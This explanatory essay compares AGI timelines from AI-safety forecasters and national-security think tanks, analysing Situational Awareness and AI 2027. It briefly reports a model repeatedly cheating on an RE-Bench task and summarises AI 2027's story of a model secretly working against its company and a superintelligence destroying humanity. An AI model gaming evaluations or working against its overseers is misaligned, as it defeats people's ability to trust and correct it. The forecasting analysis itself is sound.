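# When AGI arrives in national-security think-tank scenarios and in AI-safety forecasts

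## What it means to give a date for AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans at most or all cognitive work. AI-safety forecasters and national-security think tanks have both written detailed accounts of how AGI might arrive and what it would do to the security of states. The forecasters give a year, most often between 2027 and 2030, and argue for it. Much of the think tanks' work consists of scenarios with no arrival date. Their authors either suppose that AGI exists or choose a year and ask how capable AI might be by then.

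The forecasters tend to come from AI companies or from the research community that formed around the worry that advanced AI could escape human control. Their best-known work is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses everyone. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI, as did Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). They write for the public, the companies and Washington. Players of the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise have included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026. *AI 2027* aims for predictive accuracy and invites people who disagree to do so in public, so that anyone can check later who was right.

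The think-tank scenarios come from analysts of strategy, foresight and international relations who write for officials. They work at RAND and its European arm, at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, and at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) in Canada. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) is meant to help policymakers think ahead about rivalry between the United States and China. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, reports on a one-day workshop that CIGI held in March 2025 with the Privy Council Office, the department that serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry. The aim was to get governments to prepare, which does not obviously require settling when AGI will arrive.

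### The milestones

The meaning of a date for AGI depends on how AGI is defined, and forecasters use different thresholds. CNAS means AI that reaches human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks. Cass-Beggs and da Mota require human-level proficiency or better in most or all relevant cognitive capabilities. Kokotajlo's threshold is more demanding. According to the philosopher Toby Ord in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Kokotajlo forecasts a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A model that drafts contracts and writes software about as well as an ordinary professional might meet the CNAS definition years before any system met Kokotajlo's.

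Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds humans across most or all cognitive work. How far is again subjective. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines ASI as AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Cass-Beggs and da Mota concede that "vastly exceeding" human proficiency is vague, and suggest it might lead to an intelligence more capable than all humans combined.

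Karnofsky (2016), in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, introduced the term "transformative AI" for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He meant AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. LessWrong's *Transformative AI* points out that the term describes an effect on the world, while AGI and ASI describe capabilities. Transformative AI could in principle arrive before AGI, if several narrow systems together remade the economy. It could also arrive years after AGI, if firms and ministries were slow to adopt a general system. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, reports that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it.

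The superhuman coder, the central milestone in *AI 2027*, is much narrower. It is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company can do, faster and more cheaply. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) specifies that, with 5% of its computing budget, the company could run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 1,000 research engineers could therefore run 30,000 agents, which together would do as much coding as 900,000 copies of its best engineer. The definition covers carrying out experiments but not choosing them, so a company could have a superhuman coder and still depend on humans for ideas. The AI Futures Project now also forecasts an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers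 than stop using AI for software engineering.

A date for one milestone is no evidence for or against a date for another. Ord mentions the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose median is 2032 for AI that learns on the job as easily as a human in any white-collar work, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median is 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Part of this 13-year gap comes from disagreement about the pace of progress, and part may come from the difference between the two milestones, but we can't tell from the dates alone how much each contributes.

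The choice of definition matters more as the milestone gets closer. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence defines three thresholds for automating a sector of the economy, based on what would happen if the humans in it vanished. At "adequacy", the machines could barely keep the sector running alone. Farming hasn't reached this threshold, because combine harvesters would sit idle and nothing would be produced. At "parity", losing the machines would slow the sector more than losing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left, as it would in chess. For AI research, the post's author guesses that adequacy will come within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within one more. The same person could therefore honestly give three different dates spanning about three years. For someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, the post argues,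 a change of definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

Even a careful definition leaves some vagueness. Ord thinks that people may have trouble naming the year AI crossed their own threshold, even after it has happened. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which is easy to see from the valley but hard to locate once the mist has started. He also notes that a February 2026 piece in Nature already argued that current systems should count as AGI.

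### Five meanings of a year

Once the milestone is fixed, a year in one of these documents can still mean any of five things:

1. A modal year, which is the single most likely year of arrival. The 2027 of *AI 2027* is one.
2. A median year, by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival.
3. A range or window, such as 2028 to 2045. It means most when the author attaches a probability. Forecasters often give an 80% interval, which leaves a 10% chance of earlier arrival and a 10% chance of later arrival or none.
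4. A horizon year, in which a scenario takes place, whether or not its authors expect AGI by then. Cass-Beggs and da Mota use 2030 and remark that 2027 or 2035 would have served.
5. No year, because the authors stipulate AGI. They assume for the sake of analysis that it exists or is imminent, as CNAS does.

Modal and median years cause the most trouble because the same forecast can give both, and they can be years apart. Suppose that a forecaster, writing on the last day of 2025, assigns the following invented probabilities to when AGI will arrive.

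| Year of arrival | Chance of arrival in this period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 6% | 6% |
| 2027 | 14% | 20% |
| 2028 | 11% | 31% |
| 2029 | 9% | 40% |
| 2030 | 7% | 47% |
| 2031 | 6% | 53% |
| 2032 to 2035 | 15% | 68% |
| 2036 to 2050 | 18% | 86% |
| After 2050, or never | 14% | 100% |

Her modal year is 2027, which she gives 14%, more than any other single year. (The row for 2036 to 2050 has a higher total, but it covers fifteen years, at about 1.2% a year.) Yet she thinks it 86% likely that AGI will arrive in some other year or not at all, and she gives only a 20% chance that it will arrive by the end of 2027. Her median is the middle of 2031, when the right-hand column passes 50%. Her 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

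The median is later than the mode because of the long right tail, the 47% of her probability that lies after 2031. Suppose she becomes certain that AGI will arrive by the end of 2031 and scales up the probabilities for the six remaining years in proportion, dividing each by 0.53. Then 2026 gets about 11%, 2027 about 26% and 2028 about 21%. The cumulative probability is 38% at the end of 2027 and 58% at the end of 2028, so the median moves from 2031 to 2028, but the mode stays the same. A forecaster can therefore change her mind a great deal about the slow cases without changing the year she considers most likely.

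In the forecast by Kokotajlo that Ord describes, 2028 is the most likely year for AGI to arrive, but there is only a 27% chance that it arrives by then. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord also groups the probabilities by American presidential term. The next term gets 35% and the current one 28%, even though the current term contains the most likely year.

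The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times column, quotes Kokotajlo as predicting AI that beats humans at everything "by the end of 2027 or so". Taken literally, "by" makes this a strong claim about the right-hand column of such a table. But *AI 2027* describes 2027 as its forecasters' mode at the time of publication and says that their medians were somewhat later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) complains that several outlets compared the old modal year with newer medians and reported the whole gap as a change of mind. It admits that the old medians had not been displayed very prominently. The invented forecaster could be misreported in the same way, without revising anything, if one article gave her date as 2027 and the next gave it as 2031.

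### Forecasts and scenarios

A forecast gives the probability that a defined event will happen by a stated time, so it can be scored. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. The forecaster in the table gave a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027. If AGI does not arrive by then, she scores 0.04 and a rival who said 80% scores 0.64. If it does, their scores are swapped. An uneventful 2027 would therefore count in her favour, even though 2027 was her most likely year for AGI. Ord doubts that the public will see it that way. He suggests that most people take a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened.

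Scoring a forecast also requires a milestone that two honest judges would apply in the same way. The AI company Anthropic had described "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* begins by turning such phrases into a prediction that events could refute, because only then can it argue that the prediction will probably fail.

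A scenario is meant to prepare people for a possible future, not to predict it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota ask readers to set aside what is most likely and consider several futures, including some that look extreme, with the question "What if they occurred?" They chose these futures because each would expose neglected security problems. The exercise can succeed even if none of them comes about. It fails if it leaves officials no better prepared, which is harder to measure than a forecast's accuracy.

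*AI 2027* falls between a scenario and a forecast. It is written as a scenario and compares the exercise to the US military gaming out a war over Taiwan, but it is also presented as a best guess. Each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. A story with ten turns, each 80% likely given those before it, has about an 11% chance of being entirely right. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Lifland accepts that vague statements are more likely to be true, but he sees value in working out a specific hypothesis even when it is unlikely. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, similarly distinguishes sets of scenarios with several branches from single-path vignettes such as Kokotajlo's earlier "What 2026 looks like" (2021).

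A year in a title can also be a target. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but governments delay it until 2040. *AI 2040* calls this story "a recommendation, not a prediction".

### Hedging and declining to give a date

One way for an author to handle uncertainty about the date is to hedge across dates, that is, to give a range or several arrival times and prepare for each. The forecaster in the table, who puts 31% on arrival by the end of 2028, 37% on 2029 to 2035, and 32% on later or never, could easily do this. Because the three probabilities are nearly equal, she could divide a budget about evenly among them, with something extra for the early case if she thought the world least ready for it. Ord hedges over a wider range. His 80% interval for transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years, with a median of 2038. He allows that a policymaker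 might fairly summarize such a forecast as having no idea when it will happen. Still, he puts about a 1 in 5 chance on the next five years, which is a number a finance ministry could use.

A report can also decline to give a date, as CNAS does when it passes no judgement on whether or when AGI will emerge. Its analysis would be the same if its analysts expected AGI in two years or in thirty. It advises readers on what to do if AGI is near or already here, but not on how much to spend on that possibility compared with others.

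Scenarios with a horizon year fix the date and vary what AI can do by then, whereas a forecaster estimates when a given capability will arrive. Both approaches address the same uncertainty. In the table, for instance, the forecaster gives a 47% chance that AGI will have arrived by the end of 2030 and a 53% chance that it will not. A set of scenarios for 2030 that includes worlds with and without AGI covers both cases, but if it gives no probabilities, an official cannot tell whether to treat the AGI world as an even bet or as a remote contingency.

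## Situational Awareness and its case for 2027

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, fifteen months after OpenAI released GPT-4. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI smarter than its makers. By then he had also founded an investment firm focused on AGI (Axios, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, 2024), so he stood to profit if investors believed him. He lists his sources as public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip". Most of the case for 2027 is arithmetic on published estimates that readers can redo themselves.

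### The claim

In the first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner argues that it is "strikingly plausible" that AI could take over the job of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. He defines AGI as a system that could fully automate his own job or his friends' jobs. He allows that robotics might take longer, and that regulation might keep AI out of medicine or law even after it is good enough to do the work. His milestone is more demanding than the superhuman coder of *AI 2027*, because a researcher also has to choose the experiments.

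Aschenbrenner's confidence varies from page to page. He calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", which is compatible with a probability well below one half. Later in the chapter he writes that "we are on course for AGI by 2027", then that the error bars are large and progress could stall. An addendum places the most likely year only somewhere later in the decade. In the closing chapter, *Parting Thoughts*, he describes the whole series as the single most likely scenario but expects to have got important parts of it wrong. He attaches no percentage to 2027 in either chapter, so the date is best read as his most likely year. He is firmer about the end of the decade, by which time "we will have built superintelligence".

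### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner bases his forecast on the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He likens GPT-2, which could barely count to five in 2019, to a preschooler, and GPT-4, which outscored most high-school students on standard exams, to a smart high-schooler. He then measures what went into that jump. If as much again will go into models by the end of 2027, he thinks we should expect another jump of about the same size, from a smart high-schooler to something like an expert with a doctorate.

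He counts the inputs in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Half an OOM is about a factor of three. Training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model, had grown by about 0.5 OOMs a year for a decade and a half, mainly because companies spent more. Algorithmic efficiency had also grown by about 0.5 OOMs a year, so each year researchers could reach the same performance with about a third of the compute. The best evidence for this rate comes from image recognition between 2012 and 2021. Estimates for language models are similar but less certain, partly because the leading companies have stopped publishing their methods. Multiplying the two gains gives the growth in effective compute, which means adding their OOMs.

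| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 (2019 to 2023) | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 OOMs | 2 to 3 OOMs |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 OOMs | 1 to 3 OOMs |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 OOMs | 3 to 6 OOMs, best guess about 5 |
| "Unhobbling" | From raw model to chatbot | From chatbot to agent |

Aschenbrenner's best guess of 5 OOMs requires 3 from compute, the high end of his range, because his best guess for algorithms is 2. He thinks 2 more OOMs of compute are very likely by the end of 2027, on a cluster of chips costing tens of billions of dollars, and calls 3 plausible, at $100 billion or more. Four years at the trend rates would give only 4 OOMs in total, slightly less than his lowest estimate for the previous jump. Some of the difference depends on when the count starts. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, more than five years before the end of 2027,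 which is enough time for 5 OOMs on trend.

Five orders of magnitude (OOMs) is a factor of 100,000. If GPT-4 took three months to train, which is about 130,000 minutes, then a company with 100,000 times the effective compute could train it again in just over a minute.

Aschenbrenner's sum does not include a number for "unhobbling", his word for changes that let a model use abilities it already has. For example, prompting a model to reason step by step can improve its results on maths problems more than a tenfold increase in effective compute would. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that GPT-4's base model completed 5% of its agent tasks. That rose to nearly 40% with better training after the main run, plus tools and software to organize the model's work.

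By 2027, Aschenbrenner expects models to learn the context of a workplace as a new employee does, operate a computer as a person does, and think for much longer. He calls such a model a "drop-in remote worker". GPT-4 could reason coherently for a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words), which he equates with a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens would equal months of thought and require about 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more compute while the model answers. In an experiment with the board game Hex, 1.2 OOMs more compute spent on thinking made up for about 1 OOM less spent on training. If language models behaved the same way, 4 OOMs of extra thinking would be worth about 3 OOMs of training compute, which matches his highest estimate of the gain from new hardware.

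### From automated researchers to superintelligence

In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner estimates how many copies of an automated researcher a company could run once it had one. He expects tens of millions of AI chips by 2027, each costing about $1 an hour to run. At 2024 prices, a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens from GPT-4 Turbo, so 30 million chips would produce about a trillion tokens an hour. He supposes that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, which makes that output equivalent to nearly 200 million people. If the company kept half its chips for experiments, the rest would be equivalent to about 100 million researchers, compared with the few hundred at a leading company in 2024.

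His argument requires only that this workforce speed up research tenfold. Algorithmic progress, now 0.5 OOMs a year, would then yield 5 OOMs in one year instead of ten. That is about the gap between the preschooler and the high-schooler. He thinks another such jump, starting from AI as good as an expert researcher, would produce superintelligence.

The obstacle he takes most seriously is the shortage of compute for experiments, since 100 million automated researchers would have to share the same chips to test their ideas. His friend James Bradbury argued to him that tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning yet contribute little to the most advanced models because they lack compute. Aschenbrenner replies that most academics worked on other problems and did not know the companies' methods. He also expects automated researchers to get ten times as much out of each chip by testing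 ideas on small models, predicting results in advance and making fewer mistakes. Colleagues at AI companies agreed that avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments could cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of 3 to 10. These are good reasons to expect some gain, but he supports the full factor of ten mostly by calling the alternative "hard to believe".

Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Aschenbrenner replies that, by his rough calculation, algorithms became about 100 times as efficient over four years while a leading company's research staff grew perhaps tenfold. The next hundredfold gain should therefore need far fewer than 100 times as many researchers, and progress could sustain itself. But on his own figures, training compute also grew about 100-fold in four years. If the extra chips allowed more and larger experiments,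 they may account for much of the progress he credits to extra researchers.

He also gives a slower schedule, in case the last tenth of a researcher's job proves hard to automate. In this version, AI speeds up the work by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 to 2027. In 2027 to 2028 it does more than 90% of the job and makes progress at least three times as fast. The tenfold speed-up comes in 2028 to 2029, followed by superintelligence, still within the decade. Full automation of research would therefore come after 2027.

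### This decade or much later

Aschenbrenner used to think it odd to concentrate so much of the probability of AGI in one decade. He changed his mind because, he argues, we should be uncertain about how many orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute AGI requires, and we are passing through OOMs at a very uneven rate. He expects more than 10 this decade, whereas Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, gave 1 to 1.5 per decade at its best.

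Suppose, to use invented numbers, that at the start of 2024 a forecaster thinks AGI needs between 0 and 12 OOMs more effective compute than GPT-4, with every amount equally likely. She expects the world to gain 1 OOM a year until the end of 2031 and 1 OOM every five years after that. She therefore puts about 8% probability on AGI arriving in each year from 2024 to 2031, or 67% in all, and less than 2% on each later year. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2031, she expects the remaining 4 OOMs to take 20 years, and her median moves to 2041. So a forecaster who accepts the argument should respond to a missed deadline by adding a decade or more, rather than the year or two most people would add.

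The slowdown comes from using up one-time gains. A company that raises its spending on a model from $1 million to $100 billion gains 5 OOMs, but it cannot repeat this because the next step would exceed the output of most countries. Chip designers can specialize a chip for AI only once. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, Aschenbrenner projects that by about 2030 the largest cluster will cost over $1 trillion and draw 100 gigawatts, more than 20% of American electricity production. One more OOM with the same technology would take about twice the electricity the country produces.

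He admits that algorithms are the most uncertain part of his argument. If researchers kept finding efficiencies at the current rate after the money ran out, progress would slow by about half, and the divide between AGI this decade and AGI much later would be less stark. A government could also bring spending forward. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* calculates that a unified American project could, by the end of 2027, reach a training scale that Epoch had previously considered for the end of the decade. The project's annual cost would be a smaller share of GDP than NASA's was during the Apollo programme.

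### The objections, two years on

Two months after the series appeared, the national-security publication Lawfare ran *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024), a long critique which argues that people and models do not belong on the same scale. GPT-4 could write a grocery list in iambic pentameter, but it failed at multi-digit arithmetic and invented court cases in legal briefs, which a high-schooler would not do. The straight line on Aschenbrenner's graph measures effective compute, and he added the labels "preschooler" and "high-schooler" to it.

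Aschenbrenner concedes that the comparison with schoolchildren is flawed, but points to the poor record of people who bet against the trend. When MATH, a test of competition mathematics, was released in 2021, the best models solved about 5% of it. Professional forecasters expected slow progress, but models reached 50% within about a year and passed 90% by 2024. Kannegieter offered ARC as a counterexample, a set of abstract puzzles on which the best model scored 43% and humans averaged 84%. That evidence is out of date. By July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, had verified a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 on the original version. Aschenbrenner had also predicted that models would master GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, within a generation or two. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds that this took about 18 months and that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview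 has since scored 94.3%. The trend in test scores has held up well, but the comparison with schoolchildren doesn't establish whether such scores can tell us when a model will be able to do a whole job.

Kannegieter also complains that the case for unhobbling is all in the "future conditional", describing what could work or seems possible. Events have favoured Aschenbrenner on this point. By METR's measurements, the length of task that a model can complete half the time has grown from a few minutes for GPT-4 to at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. But unhobbling still has no agreed unit, which makes the forecast hard to test. If AGI arrived with only 3 OOMs of effective compute, Aschenbrenner could credit unhobbling with the rest, and if 6 OOMs were not enough, he could say that models were still hobbled.

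The supply of text was a more concrete worry. Meta had trained Llama 3 on over 15 trillion tokens, and a cleaned-up copy of the public web held about 30 trillion. Aschenbrenner accepted "a very real chance" that progress would stall for lack of data. He guessed that companies would solve the problem by letting models learn from their own attempts, as the Go program AlphaGo had learned by playing against itself. Kannegieter answers that, unlike Go, most work has no clear winner, and that much expertise has never been written down.

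Both were partly right. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that trial-and-error training had raised one model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%. The method works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. A computer can't check in the same way which experiment is worth running or whether a result is interesting, and those decisions separate an AI researcher from an AI coder.

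### AI doing AI research in late 2026

The physical inputs are close to the forecast. Aschenbrenner predicted that the largest training cluster would draw about 1 gigawatt in 2026. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operational AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. Aschenbrenner also thought that total AI investment could pass $1 trillion a year by 2027. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins et al.) cites an April 2026 CNBC report that the big technology companies' capital spending was on course to pass that sum in 2027. Epoch AI's newer data suggest that a data centre of the size expected for about 2028 could train a model an order of magnitude larger than he had estimated.

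Half of the forecast concerns inputs, and the other half concerns the milestone, AI that can do a researcher's work. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic (2026) reports that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, Anthropic added that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic made these ratings with its own models, and nobody outside the company has reproduced them. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI (2026) announced an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though people still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that humans had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

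Independent tests are less favourable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both results. Two cases are limited evidence, though a partial repeat with an OpenAI model had a similar outcome. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam (2026) also interprets the performance of OpenAI's models on real research tasks as flat.

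These findings are compatible. AI has largely taken over writing code at Anthropic, but in the independent test it fell short at judging what is worth doing. This is close to the first stage of Aschenbrenner's slower schedule, which has an automated engineer with weaknesses in other areas in 2026 and 2027. The findings don't establish the speed-up of 1.5 to 2 times that he predicted for this stage, because a company can automate most of its coding and still have to wait for experiments to finish. OpenAI's target for a fully automated AI researcher is March 2028, a few months after his date. With about fifteen months to go, 2027 is still possible, but the slower schedule now fits the evidence better.

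### A national-security argument

Aschenbrenner wrote for the security establishment as much as for Silicon Valley. In *The Project*, he predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, with the leading companies merging more or less voluntarily and a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site. He expects China to steal the companies' work unless the intelligence agencies protect it. He presents the government project mainly as a prediction, but he also thinks it is the only sane course. The first tenet of what he calls "AGI realism" is that superintelligence is a matter of national security.

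Policy writers took up the theme. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to secure a national programme, links to the series and warns that Chinese components could carry hidden sabotage into American data centres. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers in which specialists in AI and international relations examine the race between the United States and China. Some of the sharpest criticism of Aschenbrenner's security framing appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people concerned about AI risk publish. *Against Aschenbrenner* accuses him of massively favouring national security, failing to consider a pause properly and being too pessimistic about international cooperation.

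This argument depends heavily on the date. Kannegieter fears that leaders who think a decisive contest is three years away could justify almost anything to win it, including nationalizing companies and shutting out foreign researchers. He argues that with another decade, scientists could make progress on safety and governments could build trust. He cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could automate work like theirs by 2060. If AGI came in 2037, it would still be more than twenty years ahead of that estimate, but the case for an emergency programme would be much weaker.

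## AI 2027 and its later revisions

Aschenbrenner forecast AGI by adding up what companies would put into their models. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* ten months later, in April 2025, and relied more on a measure of capability, the length of tasks that models can finish. The team also released its forecasting code and gave ranges for most of its assumptions, so readers can see which assumptions the date depends on.

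AI 2027 is a sequel to Kokotajlo's 2021 story, "What 2026 looks like". He had promised a continuation but then joined OpenAI, which limited what he could say in public, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel. He got many things wrong in the 2021 story, but more than a year before ChatGPT he predicted models that reason step by step, sweeping controls on AI chip exports and training runs costing $100 million.

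### The story's dates

OpenBrain, a fictional American company, leads its rivals by three to nine months and concentrates on AI that can do AI research. By early 2026, its algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI, and by January 2027 three times as fast. In February 2027, China steals OpenBrain's best model. Four milestones follow in the version of the story where nobody slows down.

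| Milestone | Date in the story |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher, which extends this to all the cognitive work of AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher, vastly better at AI research than the best human | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | December 2027 |

In March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its superhuman coder, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times normal speed. Yet its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because experiments still take time and the AI is not yet good at choosing them. The speed-up reaches 10 times in June and about 50 times in September. These figures apply only to algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress. New chips keep arriving at the usual rate, so a tenfold speed-up in algorithms makes overall AI progress about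 five times as fast.

In October, a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's newest model may be working against the company. In one ending, OpenBrain continues anyway and superintelligence destroys humanity, while in the other, OpenBrain slows down and people stay in control.

AI 2027 describes its story up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, because for those years it mostly extends straight-line trends. It says the progress in its 2027 section could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower, so what takes a year in the story could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

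### Extending the time-horizon trend

The evidence for the March 2027 milestone comes mainly from METR, which gives skilled people and AI models the same tasks, mostly in software. It times the people and records how often each model succeeds. A model has a 50% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person an hour. The 80% horizon requires an 80% success rate and was about a fifth as long in METR's early data. In March 2025, METR reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Since 2024 it had doubled about every three and a half months, though this faster rate is based on few data points.

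Lifland and Jurkovic turned this trend into a date for the superhuman coder in five steps:

1. They started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, METR's result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
2. Each decided what horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose a month and a half of working time and Lifland chose ten years.
3. They estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9 months.
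4. They added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies have better models than they release.
5. They shortened the total, because AI would speed up AI research along the way.

A computer repeated the calculation thousands of times, drawing most of the numbers at random from the forecasters' ranges, and the results formed a probability distribution.

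Lifland thought that a superhuman coder would have to manage projects that would take the best engineers six months, given strong incentives. He converted those six months into ten years on METR's scale because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and its human testers are not top experts. He was very unsure of this figure, and his 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years.

The shape of the trend matters as much as its speed. In exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time, so a horizon of 15 minutes reaches two hours after three doublings of 4.5 months, or 13.5 months. In superexponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the last. Lifland and Jurkovic shortened each one by 10%, so the same three doublings take 4.5, 4.05 and 3.6 months, or about 12 months in total. The two curves are hard to tell apart at first but separate later. The dates below come from steps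 1 to 3 alone, starting in March 2025.

| | Jurkovic's requirement (1.5 months) | Lifland's requirement (10 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings needed | 10 | 16.3 |
| Exponential growth | December 2028 | April 2031 |
| Superexponential growth | August 2027 | April 2028 |

Lifland requires a horizon 80 times as long as Jurkovic does. This delays the superhuman coder by more than two years if growth is exponential, but by only about eight months if it is superexponential. Lifland gave exponential and superexponential growth a 45% chance each and a slowdown 10%, and Jurkovic's figures were similar. Their main argument for superexponential growth was that, at least for people, a two-month task is not much harder than a one-month task, while going from a one-day task to a two-day task is a bigger step. They acknowledged that this might not be true of AI.

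### Adding up the gaps

Lifland put more weight on another method, which lists what a model would still lack after mastering RE-Bench. This is METR's set of engineering tasks from AI research, such as making training code run faster. He and Jurkovic used five of the seven tasks, dropping one because models could succeed by luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept cheating. The best model scored about 0.6, close to the median person's 0.66 after eight hours. They counted the test as mastered at 1.5, roughly what the best human could achieve, and an S-shaped curve fitted to past scores reached that level in 2026.

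A model with that score would still be far from replacing the engineers at an AI company, because RE-Bench tasks involve a few hundred lines of code and a program scores each attempt on request. The forecasters therefore estimated how many months it would take to close each remaining gap at the 2024 pace of progress. Professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch did the same.

| Gap | What the AI must now handle | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
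|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Month-long projects with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Complexity | Codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback | Vague goals, with no tests supplied | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Several codebases that depend on one another | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialization | The actual projects of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
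| Cost and speed | 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other | Anything the forecasters overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The columns add up to about 43, 33 and 75 months, though medians of skewed distributions do not add exactly. The simulation then shortened these totals, because Lifland expected algorithms to be improving 8.5 times as fast by the time a superhuman coder arrived, and Jurkovic expected 5.5 times. It also halved the growth rate of computing power from 2029, when companies might run short of money.

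FutureSearch's total is so much higher partly because its forecasters worried about how much AI agents rely on feedback. They noted that agents on RE-Bench had checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with about three times for human experts. A model that works by trying things and checking the score might do badly when no score is available. Lifland had a similar worry because he had repeatedly seen models improve quickly on tasks that are easy to check, with less effect on real work than he expected.

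### Three medians and one title

Each forecaster then adjusted for factors outside the models, such as geopolitics and the economy. The median forecast for the superhuman coder was 2028 for Jurkovic (80% interval 2026 to 2040), 2030 for Lifland (2026 to after 2050) and 2033 for the FutureSearch group (2027 to after 2050). Lifland's simulations had given 2027 and 2028, but he moved his median later because he suspected the models were missing something. All three forecasts assumed that no government or company would deliberately slow down.

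The year 2027 was among the most likely in every simulation. It had also been lead author Kokotajlo's median for AGI since December 2022, and Lifland told AXRP that the story's timeline was close to that median when they started writing. In February 2025, Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028. He said the main reason was the gaps argument, which Lifland and Jurkovic had been developing in their research for the story. The team still considered 2027 the most likely year, and they published the story two months later with its 2027 dates.

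Critics complain that AI 2027 is named for a year that none of its authors would have bet on at even odds. But a story needs dates, and any single year would probably have been wrong. Moving the events to 2028 would have matched Kokotajlo's median forecast but made the story no more likely to come true.

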